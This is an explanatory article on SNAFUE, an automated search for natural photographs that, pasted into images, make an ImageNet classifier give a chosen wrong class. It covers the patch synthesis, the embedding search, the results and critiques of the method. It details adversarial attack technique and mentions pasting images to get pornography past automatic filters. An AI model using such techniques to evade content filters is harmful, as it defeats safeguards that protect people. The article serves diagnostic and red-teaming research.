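# SNAFUE: finding an image classifier's mistakes with automated copy/paste attacks

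## Why look for mistakes with ordinary images

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), an automated method for finding mistakes in image classifiers. SNAFUE searches a large collection of ordinary photographs for small images that, when pasted into a picture of one kind of object, make the classifier classify the picture as another kind chosen in advance. In one example, pasting a picture of a cat into a photograph of a photocopier makes the classifier classify the photograph as a printer.

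These image classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. They learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they assign each new photograph to one of 1,000 fixed classes, such as "photocopier", "bee" or "grey whale". The network gives every class a confidence, and its answer is the class with the highest one. The source class is what the picture shows (the photocopier), the target class is the wrong answer the attack is meant to produce (the printer), and the patch is the small square image pasted into the picture.

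### What a test score leaves out

Developers mostly judge a classifier by its score on a test set, which consists of labelled photographs not used in training. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks, explains why a good score is weak evidence that a classifier is reliable. A test set seldom covers everything a network will encounter in use, and the score doesn't reveal faults that leave accuracy unchanged, such as a harmful bias. A network can even score well because of a fault, if it relies on a quirk that the training and test photographs share.

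A test set can miss unusual combinations of objects. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, or fifty per class, and fifty photographs of photocopiers are unlikely to include many with a cat. The thousand classes give 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target, and many different objects could be pasted in for each pair. Casper and colleagues point out that searching through the test photographs a network gets wrong does not help much, because the search is limited to images already in the dataset. Other researchers apply a fixed set of describable changes to each image and check for errors, but this can only find errors caused by those changes.

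### The trouble with synthesised images

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network fail. In the classic kind, the attacker changes the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the network classifies it as a dog. When researchers amplify the change until it is visible, it usually looks like coloured noise. With an adversarial patch, the attacker can change one small region of the picture as much as they like, but nothing outside it. In a May 2023 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Casper recalled that patches from around 2017 had some visible structure but were still very hard to interpret. Later researchers used image generators to make patches with more recognisable content.

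Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell raised three objections to learning from such synthesised images. People often cannot describe the images, which makes the weaknesses they reveal hard to act on. Even when a patch shows something recognisable, further testing is needed to tell whether that feature or some hidden pattern fools the network. Synthesised images also differ from the inputs that cause trouble in practice, where failures often come from natural features that are atypical or oddly combined.

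Experimental evidence supports the worry about hidden patterns. Casper described to Filan a 2019 study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which researchers added near-invisible patterns to images so that a network would report a chosen wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. Nearly every new label looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on these images still did meaningfully well on unaltered ones. The patterns therefore carry information that networks can use, and a synthetic patch that seems to show coloured balls may also contain them.

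Ordinary photographs address two of the complaints fairly directly, because people can usually say what is in them and they resemble what a camera might record. They help less with identifying which feature fools the classifier. A photograph of a cat also contains a particular texture, colour and background, any of which might matter. Several different cat photographs that all cause the same error are better evidence that the cat is responsible than one photograph is. There was also some independent reason to expect natural images to be informative. Räuker and colleagues cite a finding that people can sometimes better predict what a neuron (a single unit of a network) will respond to from natural images that excite it than from synthesised ones.

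### Copy/paste attacks by hand

In a copy/paste attack, someone pastes one natural image into another so that the classifier reports a target class. People have also done this outside research, inserting smaller images into pornographic pictures to get the pictures past automatic filters. Before SNAFUE, researchers had published a handful of such attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and each depended on a person's insight.

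Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Activation Atlas*, found their copy/paste attacks while mapping the inside of a classifier called InceptionV1. They ran a million images through the network, recorded how strongly its neurons responded at one random position in each image, and averaged similar responses together. For each average, they synthesised a picture meant to show what would produce that response and estimated which classes the response supported. The result is a large map of small, dreamlike images. To compare two classes, they arranged the images by which of the two each one favoured.

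On the map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", the researchers noticed something that looked like a baseball on the shark side. They thought one detector in the network responded to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark" if the baseball was small and to "baseball" if it was larger.

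The map also suggested that noodles would push a frying pan towards "wok", but the pasted noodles were less effective at lowering the original classification. The researchers suspected that the training photographs contained more noodles in woks than in frying pans. They then tried ten sample patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the source class. The patches flipped about two images in five to the target, and about one in two when the researchers also chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each attack with a patch of random noise to check that the patch was not succeeding just by covering up the original object. These results are evidence that the errors were not isolated cases, though they cover a single network and patches that people had picked because they looked promising. The researchers wrote that a systematic search would probably need a different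 approach.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, automated a different part of the work, namely saying in words what a neuron responds to. For each neuron they collect the image regions *E* that excite it most, and they look for the description *d* that maximises

log p(*d* | *E*) − log p(*d*).

The first term favours descriptions that a person would give to those regions. Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any neuron, so that "patches of grass near animals" can beat "grass". If a neuron with an informative description also strongly influences some class, the description hints at an object to paste. A person still had to work out that object from the description, and each of the three resulting ImageNet attacks was made for one particular source image. The procedure also gives users no way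 to choose a source and a target beforehand and request a patch that turns one into the other.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made that kind of request possible in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They chose a source and a target class and used an image generator to make synthetic patches that pushed the network's classification of source images towards the target. Then they looked through the patches by hand for anything resembling a real object. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. In their first example, the network classifies the original picture as a bee with 55% confidence. After they paste in a traffic light, it classifies the picture as a fly with 97% confidence.

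The procedure takes the source class into account, which seems to matter. The same researchers tried a baseline inspired by the activation atlas, in which they generated images typical of "fly" and of "bee" and compared them. They found little that looked like a traffic light. They also found no sign that blue objects would make the classifier mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, although their own patches had led them to that attack. Bees and flies share most of their features, so a picture of a typical fly may contain few clues about what would get a bee classified as a fly.

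However, it is easy to underrate the human effort involved. Somebody had to look at coloured circles and think of a traffic light, when balloons might have worked as well. For all but one of the attacks they display, the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural patches, and they show the six source images, out of fifty, on which the paste raised the target confidence most. They reasonably called the evaluation a proof of concept. They wanted to reduce human involvement not only to save labour but also because people who look for recognisable objects tend to find the ones they expected. SNAFUE automates the guessing and retrying, and the researchers used it to reproduce the nine earlier ImageNet attacks they knew of. A person still looks at the resulting patches and says what they have in common.

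### Judging a tool by its use

The reason for automating hand-made attacks comes from a wider complaint about interpretability research, the study of what neural networks have learned and how they reach their outputs. Räuker and colleagues, including Casper and Hadfield-Menell, called the state of that research "largely unproductive" and asked for more work on diagnosis, debugging and shared benchmarks to give engineers tools they could use. The SNAFUE paper repeats the concern and cites several earlier critics who had noted how few interpretability tools practitioners use.

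Casper (2023), in the blog post *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, wrote that AI safety is at its core an engineering problem and that a large gap separates interpretability research from engineering use. *EIS II* (Casper, 2023) illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image system labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher named Alice traces the neurons involved and publishes a detailed explanation with five kinds of evidence. Someone edits the network accordingly, and it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few Black people. He has the data corrected and the network retrained, which mostly fixes the problem. Casper concludes that Alice's method should get no extra credit for being cleverer and that both methods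 should be judged on the same scale.

The parable is invented, so it illustrates the standard but isn't evidence for it. One reader noted that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another reader offered electric cars as a better counterexample. For a long time they were worse than petrol cars at nearly everything, and people were right to judge them more gently while the technology matured.

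What would count as useful? In a later post of the series Casper accepts three kinds of demonstration:

- **Prediction.** The tool helps someone predict how the network will handle interesting new inputs, for instance by designing an adversarial example or by detecting a trojan, a bug that someone has deliberately planted in the network.
- **Control.** The tool guides changes to the network's parameters that alter its behaviour, such as cleanly removing a trojan.
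- **Replacement.** The tool lets someone discard a network that does a nontrivial task and use a simpler, reverse-engineered system in its place.

SNAFUE belongs under prediction and doesn't help with replacement. It produces claims such as "the network will classify a photocopier with a cat in it as a printer", which anyone with the network and a few photographs can check. Casper and colleagues suggest that its patches could also be used to train a network to fix its mistakes or to test editing methods, but they leave both to future work.

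Many researchers would reject this framing. In the AXRP interview, Filan objected to Casper that if people are going to rely on neural networks for important things, a basic science of what happens inside them looks worth having, whether or not it yields a tool soon. Casper did not dispute the value of such work, but he answered that very capable systems may arrive soon, in which case many people should be working on applications now. He added that most interpretability research within AI safety already aimed at basic understanding, so more applied work would restore some balance. He also argued that practical tests show whether a field is making progress, which exploration alone does not.

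Filan pressed Casper on whether a general theory of deep learning might eventually do more good than inspecting networks one at a time. Casper had no argument against this in principle, but he was doubtful because deep learning has advanced mostly by experiment. He also thought that people had been making much the same case for basic interpretability since about 2017 without remarkable progress.

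The argument from progress signals is the most durable of these because it does not depend on a forecast or on how researchers divided their time in 2023. But it does not fully answer the objection. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research, commented under Casper's first post that useful tools might be missing because a sound plan needs parts that nobody has built yet. Casper found this plausible and asked for examples. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, pointed to Anthropic's work on superposition, the way networks pack many concepts into overlapping sets of neurons. He saw this work as necessary before anyone can make sense of the circuits in language models. The disagreement is then about whether a given piece of groundwork could credibly lead to a tool, which no benchmark on today's tools can settle. Casper calls conceptual groundwork likely useful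 but says it should not dominate.

Others have since moved toward his view. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability work by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering goals for work it can check on measurable stand-in tasks.

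### Versions of the paper

A tool that meets the usefulness standard also has to compare well with other methods, and the versions of the SNAFUE paper differ on this point. The paper appeared at the Machine Learning Safety Workshop of NeurIPS 2022, a major AI conference, and on the preprint server arXiv in November 2022. In the workshop abstract, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell list three contributions: the method, its use to find hundreds of sets of weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier, and a comparison of how well it and other interpretability tools rediscover trojans.

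A later arXiv version lists only the first two. The comparison had moved into a separate benchmark study by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and four other researchers, and the paper now summarizes its outcome in a short paragraph. The abstract also introduces the problem differently. The workshop version began with the risk that networks make mistakes, and the later one begins with "scalable oversight", which here means that people should be able to supervise neural networks effectively with methods that still work at large scale.

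## How the search works

A SNAFUE user picks a source class and a target class, and needs full access to the classifier, including its internal numbers. The program first makes synthetic patches that push the classifier's answer from the source class to the target class. It then looks for photographs that cause similar activity inside the network. In the attack that makes the classifier mistake photocopiers for printers, the program finds photographs of cats without anyone suggesting them. The classifier is ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network.

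### Making the synthetic patches

The first stage adapts a method that Casper and colleagues built in 2021 around an image generator called BigGAN and used for the bee and traffic light attack. BigGAN turns a list of random numbers and a choice of class into a picture by passing them through a series of layers. SNAFUE keeps the generator's learned parameters fixed and alters the picture by adding adjustable numbers to the generator's inputs and to the output of one internal layer. The program pastes the picture into photographs of photocopiers, measures the classifier's confidence in "printer", and calculates how to shift each adjustable number to raise that confidence. It then repeats the process with another batch of pasted pictures.

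The search uses a generator because changes to its internal numbers tend to alter whole shapes and textures. In the 2021 work, patches made by optimising pixels directly had more fine-grained patterns and fewer coherent objects, and were the least effective at fooling the network.

With the changes that Casper and colleagues describe for SNAFUE, the 2021 formula comes to roughly this. For each synthetic patch *a*, the program tries to minimise

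average of [−log p(printer | photocopier picture with *a* pasted in)] + λ · TV(*a*) + μ · log q(printer | *a*).

In the first term, p is the confidence of the classifier under attack. The term is about 4.6 when that confidence is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. The average is taken over different photographs, patch positions, and random distortions such as resizing, so a patch cannot do well by working only on one photograph or in one position. Patches trained this way can still work when printed. In 2021 the researchers printed ten of them on paper and photographed each next to nine objects, and the classifier gave the target class an average confidence of 31%.

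TV stands for total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the second term discourages speckled noise. In the third term, q is a second classifier's confidence that the patch on its own shows a printer. Without this term, the program could succeed by drawing a printer, and it would not be interesting to find that a photocopier with a printer pasted in is classified as a printer. The constants λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

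The 2021 method could also reward patches for looking realistic and for clearly resembling a single class. SNAFUE drops both rewards, which is reasonable because the synthetic patches now only guide the search for photographs, and people no longer have to recognise them. By default, the program trains 30 synthetic patches at 64 × 64 pixels and keeps the 10 that fool the classifier best.

### Finding similar photographs

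The candidates for natural patches come from existing image collections, also at 64 × 64 pixels:

| Source | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 |
| TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures | 100,000 |
| OpenSurfaces, a catalogue of surfaces and materials | 57,500 |
| Broden, a collection labelled for objects and textures (without its OpenSurfaces part) | 37,953 |
| Trojan triggers | 4 |

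These add up to 245,457, but the paper gives the total as 265,457. The difference is exactly 20,000, so the total or one of the collection sizes is probably a misprint. The four triggers were included for a separate test on planted bugs. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm again and omits the triggers from the list, but still gives "five sources" and 265,457. The discrepancy hardly affects the method in practice. The candidates need no labels, and users could add pictures of anything that worries them, including computer-generated ones.

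SNAFUE then finds which of these photographs resemble the synthetic patches by comparing their embeddings. A picture's embedding is the 512 numbers that the second-to-last layer of the classifier, ResNet-18, produces for it. The last layer uses these numbers to calculate the network's confidence in each of the 1,000 classes. Casper, Li and colleagues mention that this layer worked better than the other embeddings they tried. Two pictures with similar embeddings may look quite different to a person, which is useful because the aim is to find out what *this network* treats as alike.

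The program compares the embedding *u* of a photograph with the embedding *v* of a synthetic patch by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The 512 numbers in each list are never negative, so the similarity lies between 0 (no active features in common) and 1 (the same features in the same proportions). Each photograph gets ten similarities, one per synthetic patch, and the program ranks it by the highest, so a photograph can rank well by closely resembling a single patch.

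The synthetic patches push the classifier towards "printer", so their embeddings may well resemble those of real printers, and the nearest photographs may just show printers. SNAFUE therefore discards any photograph for which "printer" is among the classifier's ten most confident classes, then takes the 300 highest-ranked photographs from the rest.

A cut-off of ten classes out of a thousand is fairly strict, and it will also remove some pictures that contain no printer but score fairly high for that class. But the filter relies on the same network whose mistakes the user is looking for, so if the network fails to recognise an odd picture of the target class, that picture stays in.

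### Two weightings

Before comparing anything, SNAFUE adjusts the synthetic embeddings. The first adjustment plays down features that vary a lot from one synthetic patch to another, presumably because such features are less likely to be what fools the classifier. For each feature *j* the program takes the coefficient of variation, cv, which is the standard deviation across the patches divided by the mean (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). The weight is

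*w*ⱼ = 1 − cvⱼ, or 0 if cvⱼ is greater than 1.

The second adjustment is meant to give more influence to the patches that work best. If δᵢ is the average rise in the classifier's confidence in the target class when the program pastes in patch *i*, then that patch gets the weight

*h*ᵢ = (δᵢ − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min).

The program sets any negative δ to zero first. A made-up case with three patches and three features shows both calculations:

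| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | δ | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Patch B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| *w* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | |

Feature 1 never varies, so it keeps its full weight. Feature 2 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it gets half weight. Feature 3 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, so it gets zero weight. The first weighting turns patch B into (2, 1, 0), and the second halves that to (1, 0.5, 0).

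The halving has no effect, however, because cosine similarity depends only on the proportions within a list, and (1, 0.5, 0) has the same proportions as (2, 1, 0). Patch B therefore influences the ranking as much as patch C does, even though C fools the classifier much better. The weighting affects only patch A, because multiplying by its weight of 0 turns its whole embedding into zeros. If the code follows the printed formulas, the second weighting only removes the weakest patch, or several patches if they tie for last place. Multiplying the similarities themselves by *h* would have achieved the stated aim of giving successful patches more influence.

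The first weighting affects the ranking. SNAFUE applies it to the synthetic patches but not to the photographs, so a photograph scores lower if it has a feature with weight zero. In the example, feature 3 has weight zero. A photograph with the embedding (4, 2, 0) has a similarity of 1 to patch B, while one with (4, 2, 4) has a similarity of only 0.75.

The threshold also gives a weight of 0 to a feature that is equally strong in five of ten patches and absent from the other five, because its coefficient of variation is just above 1. A feature that is equally strong in six and absent from four has a weight of only about 0.14. The search therefore concentrates on features that most of the synthetic patches share.

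### Screening on real pictures

So far, SNAFUE has examined each photograph by itself. A cat picture whose embedding resembles that of a synthetic patch may still have no effect when pasted onto a photocopier, so SNAFUE tests all 300 remaining candidates. It enlarges each one to 100 × 100 pixels and pastes it at random places into the 50 photocopier pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which are 256 × 256 pixels. It then keeps the 10 patches that most increase the classifier's confidence in "printer". In the photocopier example, this procedure selected pictures of cats.

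A patch of this size covers about 15% of the picture. By default, the 2021 patches covered only a sixteenth, or about 6%.

The paper reports results as a success rate:

success rate = share of patched pictures classified as the target − share of unpatched pictures classified as the target.

Suppose the classifier labels 20 of the 50 photocopiers "printer" with a cat added, and 2 of the same 50 without it. The success rate is then 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. The subtraction matters for classes this similar because the network will confuse some photocopiers with printers even without the cat.

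Unlike the random-noise comparison in the activation atlas work, the subtraction does not correct for the patch hiding part of the photocopier. This could raise the success rates of all 300 finalists, but it cannot easily explain why some succeed more often than others, since they are all the same size.

The program also chooses patches by how much they raise the classifier's confidence in the target class, while the paper reports the success rate, which is the share of pictures where the target becomes the classifier's top answer. A patch could raise the confidence in "printer" from 5% to 40% on every picture and still have a success rate of zero if "photocopier" stays at 50%. Choosing by confidence makes sense because the program can then compare patches even when few answers change.

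A more serious concern is that the reported rates apparently come from the same pictures that the program used to choose the patches. Both steps used 50 pictures per source class, and the validation set has no more than that. The best 10 out of 300 patches will have scored highest partly through luck with these particular pictures and positions, so they would probably score somewhat lower on new pictures of photocopiers.

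### What an attack costs

With 50 source pictures, trying every photograph in the pool would take between 12.3 and 13.3 million classifications for a single pair of classes, depending on which total for the pool is right. Screening 300 photographs takes 15,000 classifications.

Embedding the whole pool takes another 245,000 to 265,000 runs through the network, but the program has to do this only once per classifier because the photographs' embeddings don't depend on the source or the target. Each new attack needs new embeddings only for its synthetic patches.

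Training those synthetic patches takes most of the computation. Each patch takes 64 batches of 32 insertions, so the 30 patches in an attack take 30 × 64 × 32 = 61,440 insertions. That is about four times the number of classifications in the screening. Each insertion also takes more computation than a screening classification, because the program has to work backwards through the classifier and the generator to determine how to improve the patch. Casper and colleagues describe training as the main bottleneck and screening as a marginal addition.

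Even if one training insertion took as much compute as five ordinary classifications, an attack would take the equivalent of about 322,000 classifications, roughly a fortieth of what an exhaustive search would need. But an exhaustive search would not miss an effective photograph in the pool just because its embedding resembled none of the synthetic patches.

### Testing the settings

The authors call their default numbers arbitrary and tested two of them on 100 randomly chosen pairs of source and target classes. In one test, they varied how many photographs the program screens before it keeps the best 10. Screening more photographs gave more successful patches.

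The other test varied the number of synthetic patches. More surprisingly, every setting from 4 to 64 did about equally well. The program used the best 10 patches as usual, or all of them when there were fewer than 10.

Both results cover only the 10 most successful of the 100 attacks, according to the graph labels in the conference version of *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Random pairs are mostly unrelated classes, for which copy/paste attacks seldom work, so averaging over all 100 might have hidden any differences. But the top 10 don't show whether extra synthetic patches would help with harder pairs. The researchers used the same 100 pairs for every setting, which makes the settings easier to compare but means that the points on the graphs are not independent evidence.

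Casper and colleagues think the number of synthetic patches matters so little because different training runs for the same pair tend to produce very similar patches. Using fewer patches makes it easier to run many attacks. Training 4 patches takes 8,192 insertions, less than a seventh of the default.

SNAFUE may miss some of a network's weaknesses. If patches can make the network mistake photocopiers for printers for several unrelated reasons, but the synthetic patches keep exploiting the same one, SNAFUE will keep returning photographs related to that one. The authors suggest that future work should produce more diverse synthetic patches. More diversity would not be enough under the formulas as printed, because the first weighting ignores any feature that only a minority of the patches contain. To find several weaknesses, the search would probably have to sort the synthetic patches into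 groups first and then weight the features within each group.

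## What it found in an ImageNet classifier

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell first ran SNAFUE on mistakes that people had already found by hand. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes and 100 pairs of classes with little in common. All three experiments used ResNet-18.

### The nine known attacks

Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers: three from the activation atlas, three from Hernandez and colleagues' descriptions of neurons, and three from the 2021 work with synthetic patches. SNAFUE produced ten natural patches for each attack, and in every case some of them worked. In most cases the patches showed much the same features as the handmade ones, and some showed features that the earlier researchers had not identified.

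Three of the nine attacks, those from Hernandez and colleagues, are easier tests than the rest. The replication used the same single photographs as the originals, so each patch only had to work on one picture, which is weak evidence about the class as a whole. For the other six, SNAFUE trained and tested its patches on many pictures of the source class.

The authors judged by eye whether the new patches resembled the old ones, and they set no minimum success rate for a replication. They also tested only attacks known to work. The 2021 researchers had also tried to make the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies, but their patches failed, and the replication left that attack out. Including it would have shown whether SNAFUE could do better.

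Still, the activation atlas attacks were on InceptionV1 and the 2021 attacks were on ResNet-50, so SNAFUE found similar weaknesses in a different network. This suggests that some of these weaknesses come from the ImageNet photographs these networks were all trained on.

### Five thousand easily confused pairs

Earlier copy/paste attacks had worked best between related classes, so Casper and colleagues chose such pairs for their broad search. They took the validation photographs of each of the 1,000 classes, averaged ResNet-18's confidence in every other class, and used the five classes with the highest averages as targets. This gave 5,000 attacks with ten natural patches each, or 50,000 patches in total.

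Of these patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. Among the best patches from each attack, 963 out of 5,000 (19.3%) did, although the paper gives the percentage as 19.5%.

About four attacks in five produced no patch that worked at least half the time. The other 963 attacks produced 3,451 such patches, an average of 3.6 out of ten per attack, so a person usually has several photographs to compare.

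The abstract claims "hundreds" of easily describable vulnerabilities, which is consistent with the figure of 963 attacks, but the authors did not count how many of those a person could describe. They say the examples they show are some of their favourites.

The paper also reports that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the classifier on at least one source picture. This is a very weak criterion, because each attack pairs ten patches with 50 pictures, which gives 500 chances to succeed. If each chance had an independent 2% probability of success, we would expect fewer than one of the 5,000 pairs to fail. ResNet-18 also already confuses these classes, so some pictures may need only a small change to be misclassified. The paper doesn't say whether the tests excluded pictures that the network got wrong without a patch.

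The 50% threshold is much more demanding, but both counts are probably somewhat too high, because SNAFUE apparently chose its patches on the same 50 pictures that the authors used to score them. Ignoring the subtraction for unpatched pictures, a patch that works on 43% of all photographs of a class has about a one in five chance of working on at least half of a random sample of 50. The figure of 963 involves further selection, since it counts only the best patch from each ten.

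### Comparison with pieces of the real target

As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of real target-class pictures and screened them at the same ratio. These patches fooled the classifier more often than SNAFUE's did, with a success rate of 10.4% compared with 6.9%.

The control had an advantage over SNAFUE. SNAFUE discards photographs that the classifier associates with the target class, which rules out the most obvious way of getting the target as an answer. It is also debatable whether answering "printer" for a picture that contains part of a printer is a mistake. SNAFUE still reached two thirds of the control's rate with photographs that are mostly supposed to show something else. The task is hard because the original object still fills most of the picture, and even the control had a low rate.

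But the control only shows what happens when the patch contains the target. The paper reports no baseline with random photographs, so we can't tell how well arbitrary ones would do. A baseline could have been made by drawing 300 random photographs for each pair, applying the same filter, screening them on the source pictures and keeping the best ten.

Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 6.9% is due to the synthetic patches and embeddings and how much to the screening. Screening contributes, because the patches improved when the program screened more photographs. And when the network gives two classes similar scores, covering part of the object with almost anything may sometimes change its classification.

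The nearest available figures come from the 2021 study, in which Casper and colleagues pasted natural pictures of randomly chosen target classes into other photographs. The average confidence in the target class was 0.0024 with whole pictures and 0.0018 with pieces cut from their centres, compared with 0.001 for a classifier that spread its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes. Natural patches that nobody has selected therefore have almost no effect between arbitrary classes. However, those patches covered less than half as much of the picture as SNAFUE's, the network was ResNet-50, and most of the classes were unrelated, so the figures are weak evidence of how screened random photographs would do between similar classes.

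### From clothing to traffic

To test classes with little in common, Casper and colleagues chose a problem that affects safety, a vehicle's vision system failing to detect a pedestrian. They used ten kinds of clothing as source classes, including jerseys, suits and trench coats, because clothing often appears in pictures of people. The ten target classes were related to traffic, such as fire engines, tow trucks, street signs and traffic lights. They ran one attack for each pair of source and target, for a total of 100 attacks and 1,000 natural patches.

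Only one of the 1,000 patches succeeded on at least half of the source pictures. The synthetic patches usually met that mark, so the network does have weaknesses between these classes, but pasting in ordinary photographs hardly exploits them. The authors think this points to a limitation of either SNAFUE or copy/paste attacks in general.

If a few photographs in the pool would work well and SNAFUE overlooked them, a better search could find them. If none would, the synthetic patches must rely on something the photographs lack, perhaps hidden patterns or unnaturally strong versions of ordinary features. Testing every photograph in the pool on a single clothing and traffic pair would be feasible and would help show which explanation is right.

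By the looser criterion, 54% of the patches worked on at least one picture, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. These numbers are slightly more informative than the corresponding result for similar classes, because a network should seldom mistake a cardigan for a trolleybus without a patch. But a patch that works on one picture in 50 is still weak evidence for a general claim such as "this object makes people in cardigans look like trolleybuses".

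The experiment also differs from the driving problem that motivated it. It uses a jersey as a stand-in for a pedestrian. ResNet-18 gives a whole photograph one label, while a driving system has to locate people among many other things in a scene.

### Two kinds of flaw

Casper and colleagues argue that SNAFUE can uncover two kinds of flaw. One is dataset bias, in which the training photographs lead the network to learn the wrong thing. In their examples, cats make the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. People photograph cats in boxes and children on tricycles, so a network could raise its training score by treating the cat or the child as a clue.

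The other kind comes from how the network represents images. It may treat different things as nearly equivalent, even if the training objective was sound. For example, this network associates black and white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. Casper and colleagues call this misgeneralization in the 2023 benchmark study.

The examples are easy to believe, but the authors assigned the causes by looking at the patches. They don't report whether cats appear more often in the carton photographs than in the envelope photographs, which would be the simplest check for dataset bias. A stronger check would be to remove the cats from the carton photographs, retrain the network and repeat the attack. For the birds and whales, they write only that the error is "presumably" due to the network's representations.

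SNAFUE's search method makes this distinction harder to draw. It selects photographs whose embeddings in the network resemble those of synthetic patches, and it chose the cat that looks somewhat like a carton in the same way as the birds. That similarity therefore can't show that the birds belong to a separate category.

A flaw in the representation may also have a cause in the data. Killer whales are black and white in nearly every photograph, so a network that learns to rely on those colours is responding to a regularity in its training set, as it does with cats and cartons. A more defensible distinction is between features of the target itself (a killer whale's colours) and things that tend to appear near it (a cat in a box). The patches give some evidence about that distinction, but they don't show what caused the network to learn either association.

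The activation atlas researchers had noticed a similar contrast, with somewhat more direct evidence. They suspected that the network associated noodles with "wok" because of what the training photographs contained. But *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* also describes "multi-use" features, detectors that respond to very different things that look alike. When the researchers compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they found something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba side, and the same internal activity also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. The researchers then added something resembling that feature to a snorkel picture to see how the answer changed. SNAFUE gives its users the photographs but no comparable account of what the network is detecting.

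### When the search goes wrong

Casper and colleagues list five ways SNAFUE can fail, which may overlap. For example, the pool may contain no photograph with the relevant feature, or the search may miss one that is there. The user cannot easily notice either failure, because the attack would also find nothing if the network were sound. Finding no successful patches is therefore poor evidence that a network is safe from them.

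The program can also return features of the target class that its filter missed. In an attack meant to make the network mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants, it chose pictures of African elephants. The patches worked, but they mainly show that the network confuses two kinds of elephant. The paper doesn't report how many of the 3,451 successful patches are like this. The number could be substantial, because the targets were classes that the network confuses with the source, and such classes often have close relatives.

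Other patches work but are hard to interpret. The photographs that made the classifier mistake damselflies for dragonflies didn't look much alike, so they suggested no simple explanation. The patches meant to make it mistake a redbone for a vizsla (both dog breeds) had too much in common. The brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass might have been responsible. A person could test these by pasting in grass without a dog, or a brown animal against another background, but that brings back some of the manual work that SNAFUE was meant to remove.

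### Putting the patches into words

In 2023, Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the final step, which is identifying what the ten patches have in common. They used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to caption each patch separately. They then gave the ten captions to ChatGPT 3.5 and asked for one caption describing what all or most of the images had in common.

They tried this on the five attacks that illustrate the two kinds of flaw. It worked well for the cats and the children. For the black and white birds and the red cars, the summaries named the objects but missed important qualities such as colour. For the parallel lines, ChatGPT found no common theme. They concluded that a person was clearly better at the task. One likely reason is that ChatGPT was given only the captions. If BLIP's caption was "a bird on a rock", ChatGPT had no information about the bird's colours.

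Newer models can examine pictures directly, and researchers now use them to find and label failures, mostly in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a questioner trained by trial and error found 126 failures without manual work, against 109 for the best alternative. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) used an automated loop that started with a list of suspected weaknesses in a small model, rewrote every one, and added kinds that the list did not cover, including refusals and gibberish arithmetic. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort errors into 12 categories, such as counting and spatial relations, and found that leading models share many failures. *AgentVQA* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro in a similar way, with a separate list of error types for each field. Finding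 and sorting failures automatically is thus well established, although the results depend on the judgement of the models that do the checking. Categories such as "counting" are also much broader than the finding that a cat makes the classifier mistake an envelope for a carton, and a fixed list omits any kind of error that its writers did not foresee.

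## Tests on planted bugs and Casper's later views

When photographs of brown dogs on grass make a classifier mistake a redbone for a vizsla, nobody can look up whether the dog or the grass caused the error. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the bug themselves. In the 2023 benchmark study, Casper and colleagues trained a network to give particular wrong answers in response to particular features, then tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify those features. Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could mark each guess right or wrong.

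The feature that sets off such a trojan is called its trigger. Security researchers worry most about triggers that people can't see. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that most people would recognise, because they wanted to test tools meant for human oversight.

### Twelve trojans

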